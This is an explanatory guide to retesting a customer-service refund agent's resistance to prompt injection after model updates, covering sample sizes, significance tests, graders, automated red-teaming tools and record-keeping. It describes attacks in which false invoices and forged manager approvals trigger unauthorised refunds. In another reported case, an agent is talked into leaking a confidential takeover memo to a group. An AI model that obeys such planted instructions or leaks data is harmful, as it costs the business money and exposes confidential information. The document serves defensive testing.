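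CAISI's red team found that a good score on old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. The suite becomes even less informative as engineers tune defences to it. Suppose a suite consists of ten stored invoices that cite a false refund policy, and an engineer tells the agent to ignore any policy quoted in an invoice. The suite's attack success rate falls to zero, but a customer who quotes the same false policy in the chat may still get a refund.

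Models can have the same problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on limited sets of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them. So when they trained GPT-5.6, they used the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded all coding-agent tasks from this training.

The refund company could hide a third of its stored attacks from the engineers who write its defences. If the visible attacks stop working but the hidden ones still succeed, the defence works better against the attacks the engineers have seen than against the wider threat. Once an engineer has used a hidden attack to design a repair, the tester needs to replace that attack. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a tool that could help by turning fixed attack templates into adaptive attacks, and it aims for attacks that differ substantially.

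If every attack fails in the retest, testers should check that the test can detect the weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, which is a run of the same procedure on a system known to have the weakness. The company could keep a copy of its agent without any warnings about false invoices. If the attacks fail against that copy too, they are too weak or the test setup is broken. Testers should also exclude attempts that never reached the model, for instance because the file converter rejected the invoice.

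### Whether the difference is real

As the first section showed, if all 60 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval. The number of failed attempts needed to accept a low rate depends on how serious a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, an evaluator initially considers true rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, and judges a missed weakness 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The evaluator would need 915 failed attempts in a row before accepting the lower rate.

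Comparing two tests is harder because both results contain random error. Fisher's exact test is a standard method for small counts. If two of 100 attempts succeeded in one test and eight of 100 in the other, it calculates how often chance alone would split the ten successes at least that unevenly.

| Successes in first test | Successes in retest | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 0.06 |
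| 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.03 |
| 2 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | Less than 0.000001 |

A rise from 2% to 8% is therefore not clear evidence of a change with 100 attempts in each test, but it is overwhelming evidence with 1,000. The p-value of 0.10 doesn't show that the agent is as safe as before either, because the test was too small to tell. The company would need about 240 attempts in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. Detecting smaller differences takes far more attempts. Kaur calculates that a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 per version.

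A single successful attack can disprove some claims. If the company claims that no single refund above $200 can go through without approval, one unapproved refund above that amount disproves the claim, whatever the p-value. The tester should reproduce the success to rule out a fault in the test, then report it.

These calculations assume independent attempts. If a tester runs ten invoices ten times each, the 100 results give less information than 100 independent ones, because an invoice that works once will probably work again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per invoice and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. The 100 attempts count as about 53 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 18 if it is 0.5. Repeated runs still show how reliably each invoice works, but the company usually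 learns more about its overall risk by testing more invoices.

Adaptive attacks need a different way of counting trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again with another tester, or at least with no memory of the first attempt.

The definition of success must also stay the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 chances at each goal and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better. The refund company could make the same mistake by running each invoice once in March and ten times in June, and counting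 an invoice as a success if any run succeeded. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the reported rate would rise from 2% to about 18% even if the agent hadn't changed.

### Pairing the attacks and changing one thing at a time

The company can learn more from the same number of attempts if it runs each invoice against both the old and the new version. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results, uses only the invoices that gave different outcomes. Suppose two of 100 invoices fool the old version, and those two plus six others fool the new one. All six differing results go against the new version. If the versions were equally resistant, a split that uneven would happen about 3% of the time, compared with 10% in the unpaired test.

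Pairing doesn't always help. If the two old successes stopped working and eight different invoices started working, the p-value would be 0.11. The list of changed outcomes would still be useful, because all eight invoices might contain a claim that a manager had approved them.

Everything else about the two versions should stay the same. Badagi and colleagues consider it riskiest to change the model and the prompts together, and advise testing the new model with the old prompts first. If the gateway and the model changed in the same week, the refund company should run the new model through the old gateway, then add the new gateway. Otherwise it won't know which change to reverse.

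One attack can also affect the next. An invoice from the first attempt may stay in the document store and turn up in the second. To prevent this, *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restored a clean copy of each application before every attempt. The company should do the same with its test copy, and alternate attempts between the old and new versions so that a temporary fault at the provider affects both.

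A paired test is impossible if the provider has already replaced the old model. The company then has to compare the new results with its stored ones, so it should keep the outcome of every attack and not just the total. This comparison is weaker than a paired test because other things may have changed since the first test.

### What automated testing costs and finds

Zhou and colleagues tested four automated red-teaming tools, PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam, on ten open-source agent applications. Each tool tried 46 scenarios three times each, and every scenario had an attack goal, such as leaking a customer's data or causing an unauthorised refund. The tools succeeded in 21% to 25% of their runs. PyRIT used about 12,000 tokens per run, which would cost between half a cent and two cents at GPT-4.1 mini's prices. Its 138 runs would have cost less than $3 in total, excluding the engineers'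 work connecting it to the applications.

Using several tools added little, as all four together reached 18 of the 46 goals and the best single tools reached 15. No attack succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home and a system for managing servers. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't show that an agent is secure. In one banking run, a note on an invoice got the assistant to select the attacker as the payee, but the assistant then asked the user for confirmation and the test ended. The tools also had only one try per run when they planted text for an agent to read. The refund company could give them many more tries.

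The simplest useful feature of these tools is that they keep trying after a refusal. In one case, an agent refused to reveal a confidential memo about a company takeover. The tool then invented an approval from a project lead, and by the fifth round the agent had obtained the memo's contents from another agent and posted them to the group. A test that replayed a single stored message would have recorded only the refusal.

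For ordinary break-in tests, the best comparison with people comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, took part in two versions:

| Tester | Cost | Valid findings | Place among 15 |
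|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | $2,000 each | 3 to 13 each | 1st to 13th |
| ARTEMIS, several models | $59 an hour | 9 of 11 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | $18 an hour | 6 of 11 | 7th |

The widely quoted price of $18 an hour is therefore for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional's salary, which Lin and colleagues put at $60 an hour. Both versions used models from 2025, and current models would probably perform better at the same price.

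The professionals and ARTEMIS missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on Windows machines through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. The test was shorter than most penetration tests. The university's IT staff also knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

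Expert prompt injection testing costs more. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or roughly $139 an hour. The refund company could not afford that after every model update, but it could pay for a day or two after a major one. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) suggests that people can use their understanding of the business to devise new attacks, while automated agents can work through any interface but need detailed instructions. Human testers should therefore look for new attack ideas, and software should try each one hundreds of times.

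### When the grader changes

A person or an automated grader has to determine whether each attack succeeded. Many teams use a language model as the grader because it can process thousands of conversations cheaply. But if the grader uses a hosted model, that model can change between tests, just as the agent's model can.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If the true success rate is *α*, the grader catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then the expected measured rate is:

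*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose 2% of false invoices work and the grader catches 95% of them. If it also wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%. If an update makes the grader stricter and it wrongly counts 6% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 7.8%. The company would see an apparent jump in successful attacks even though the agent had not changed. False alarms have this large an effect because almost all the attempts fail.

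Grading errors can distort the comparison even when both tests use the same grader. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a grader is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time, but it reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A new model that phrases its refusals differently from the old one could distort the comparison in the same way.

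The best solution is to avoid a model grader where possible. Zhou and colleagues checked the applications' records, for example to see whether any payments were newly marked as refunded, and ignored the tools' reports of success. The refund company's dummy payment service already provides such a record. A model grader is still useful for harms that leave no record there, such as a false promise to a customer in the chat.

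When a test is graded automatically, the company should record the grader's version and instructions, and keep about 100 conversations that people have graded by hand. It can try any new grader on this set first, then use it to regrade the old test's conversations before comparing the two tests. When there are only a few apparently successful attacks, people should also read every one. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a human-written set, but only after a check showed that the one success recorded by the automatic grading was a mistake.

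In an automated attack, the grader's results also guide the attack software. If the grader wrongly reports a success, the software may stop before it finds a real one. Changing the grader can therefore affect which attacks the software finds. Regrading the old conversations won't correct for that, so the company would have to run the attacks again.

### Acting on the result

The company should decide before the retest which results would lead to which action. Otherwise, people who want to keep the agent running may find reasons to accept whatever rate the test produces. There are four main outcomes:

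- **Confirm the old result.** The fresh attacks found nothing serious, and the test was large enough to detect a rise that would matter. The result gets a new date and new pins.
- **Restrict the system.** Some attacks work, but a control outside the model can limit the harm. Staff might approve every refund that depends on an uploaded document.
- **Repair it and test again.** The second test should include variations on the successful attacks and a set of ordinary refund requests.
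- **Withdraw it.** The possible harm is serious, no outside control limits it, and repairs have failed. The company might turn off the agent's refund tool for good and keep the agent for questions about the returns policy.

An inconclusive result, such as the rise from two successes to eight, isn't enough to confirm the earlier result. The company should keep any interim restriction in place and run more attempts by a set date.

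The test of a repair should include ordinary requests, because a defence can make an agent worse at its job. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested a defence that turns outside text into an image before the model reads it, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the text. On customer-service tasks, success rates stayed within about two percentage points of the original. On software tasks, they fell by nine to ten points for two of the three models. The defence also offers no protection against an attacker who supplies an image, so a refund company that used it would need to test scanned invoices separately.

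### What to write down

The record should let another tester repeat the work. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a finding to include the attacker's abilities, the steps, the resulting state of the system and the conditions under which the attack works. Badagi and colleagues add the exact prompt, including any text the software inserted while running. Kaur's template for a clean result includes the number of independent trials, what counted as one trial, and how many times each prompt ran.

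For an invented retest after a model update, the refund company might record this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Provider released a new dated version of the model |
| Configuration | New model; all other pins the same as in the March test |
| Scope | 100 stored invoices on both versions, one run each, and one day of fresh attacks by a tester |
| Left out, and why | Break-in test, because it doesn't depend on the model |
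| How success was judged | Requests received by the dummy payment service |
| Result | Old version 2, new version 8; all six new successes claim a manager's approval |
| Fresh attacks | One success, using a forged staff message in the chat; it fails on the old version |
| Decision | Stay on the old version; repair the instructions and test again within 14 days |
| Decided by | Head of security |
| Reopen if | The provider sets a retirement date for the old version, or anyone reports a new way to fake approval |

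The team then updates the register. The March result still applies to the old model. The new model gets its own entry, with a claim that the company has not yet supported. The team also adds the eight successful invoices and the forged message to the regression suite, recording the condition that made each one work.

Recording those conditions makes later events easier to match to earlier tests. If another retailer reports that criminals are forging messages from shop managers, an engineer can search the register for "approval" and find that the company has already tested something similar. The engineer can then check whether the new report describes a different route or reason, and test only what differs.
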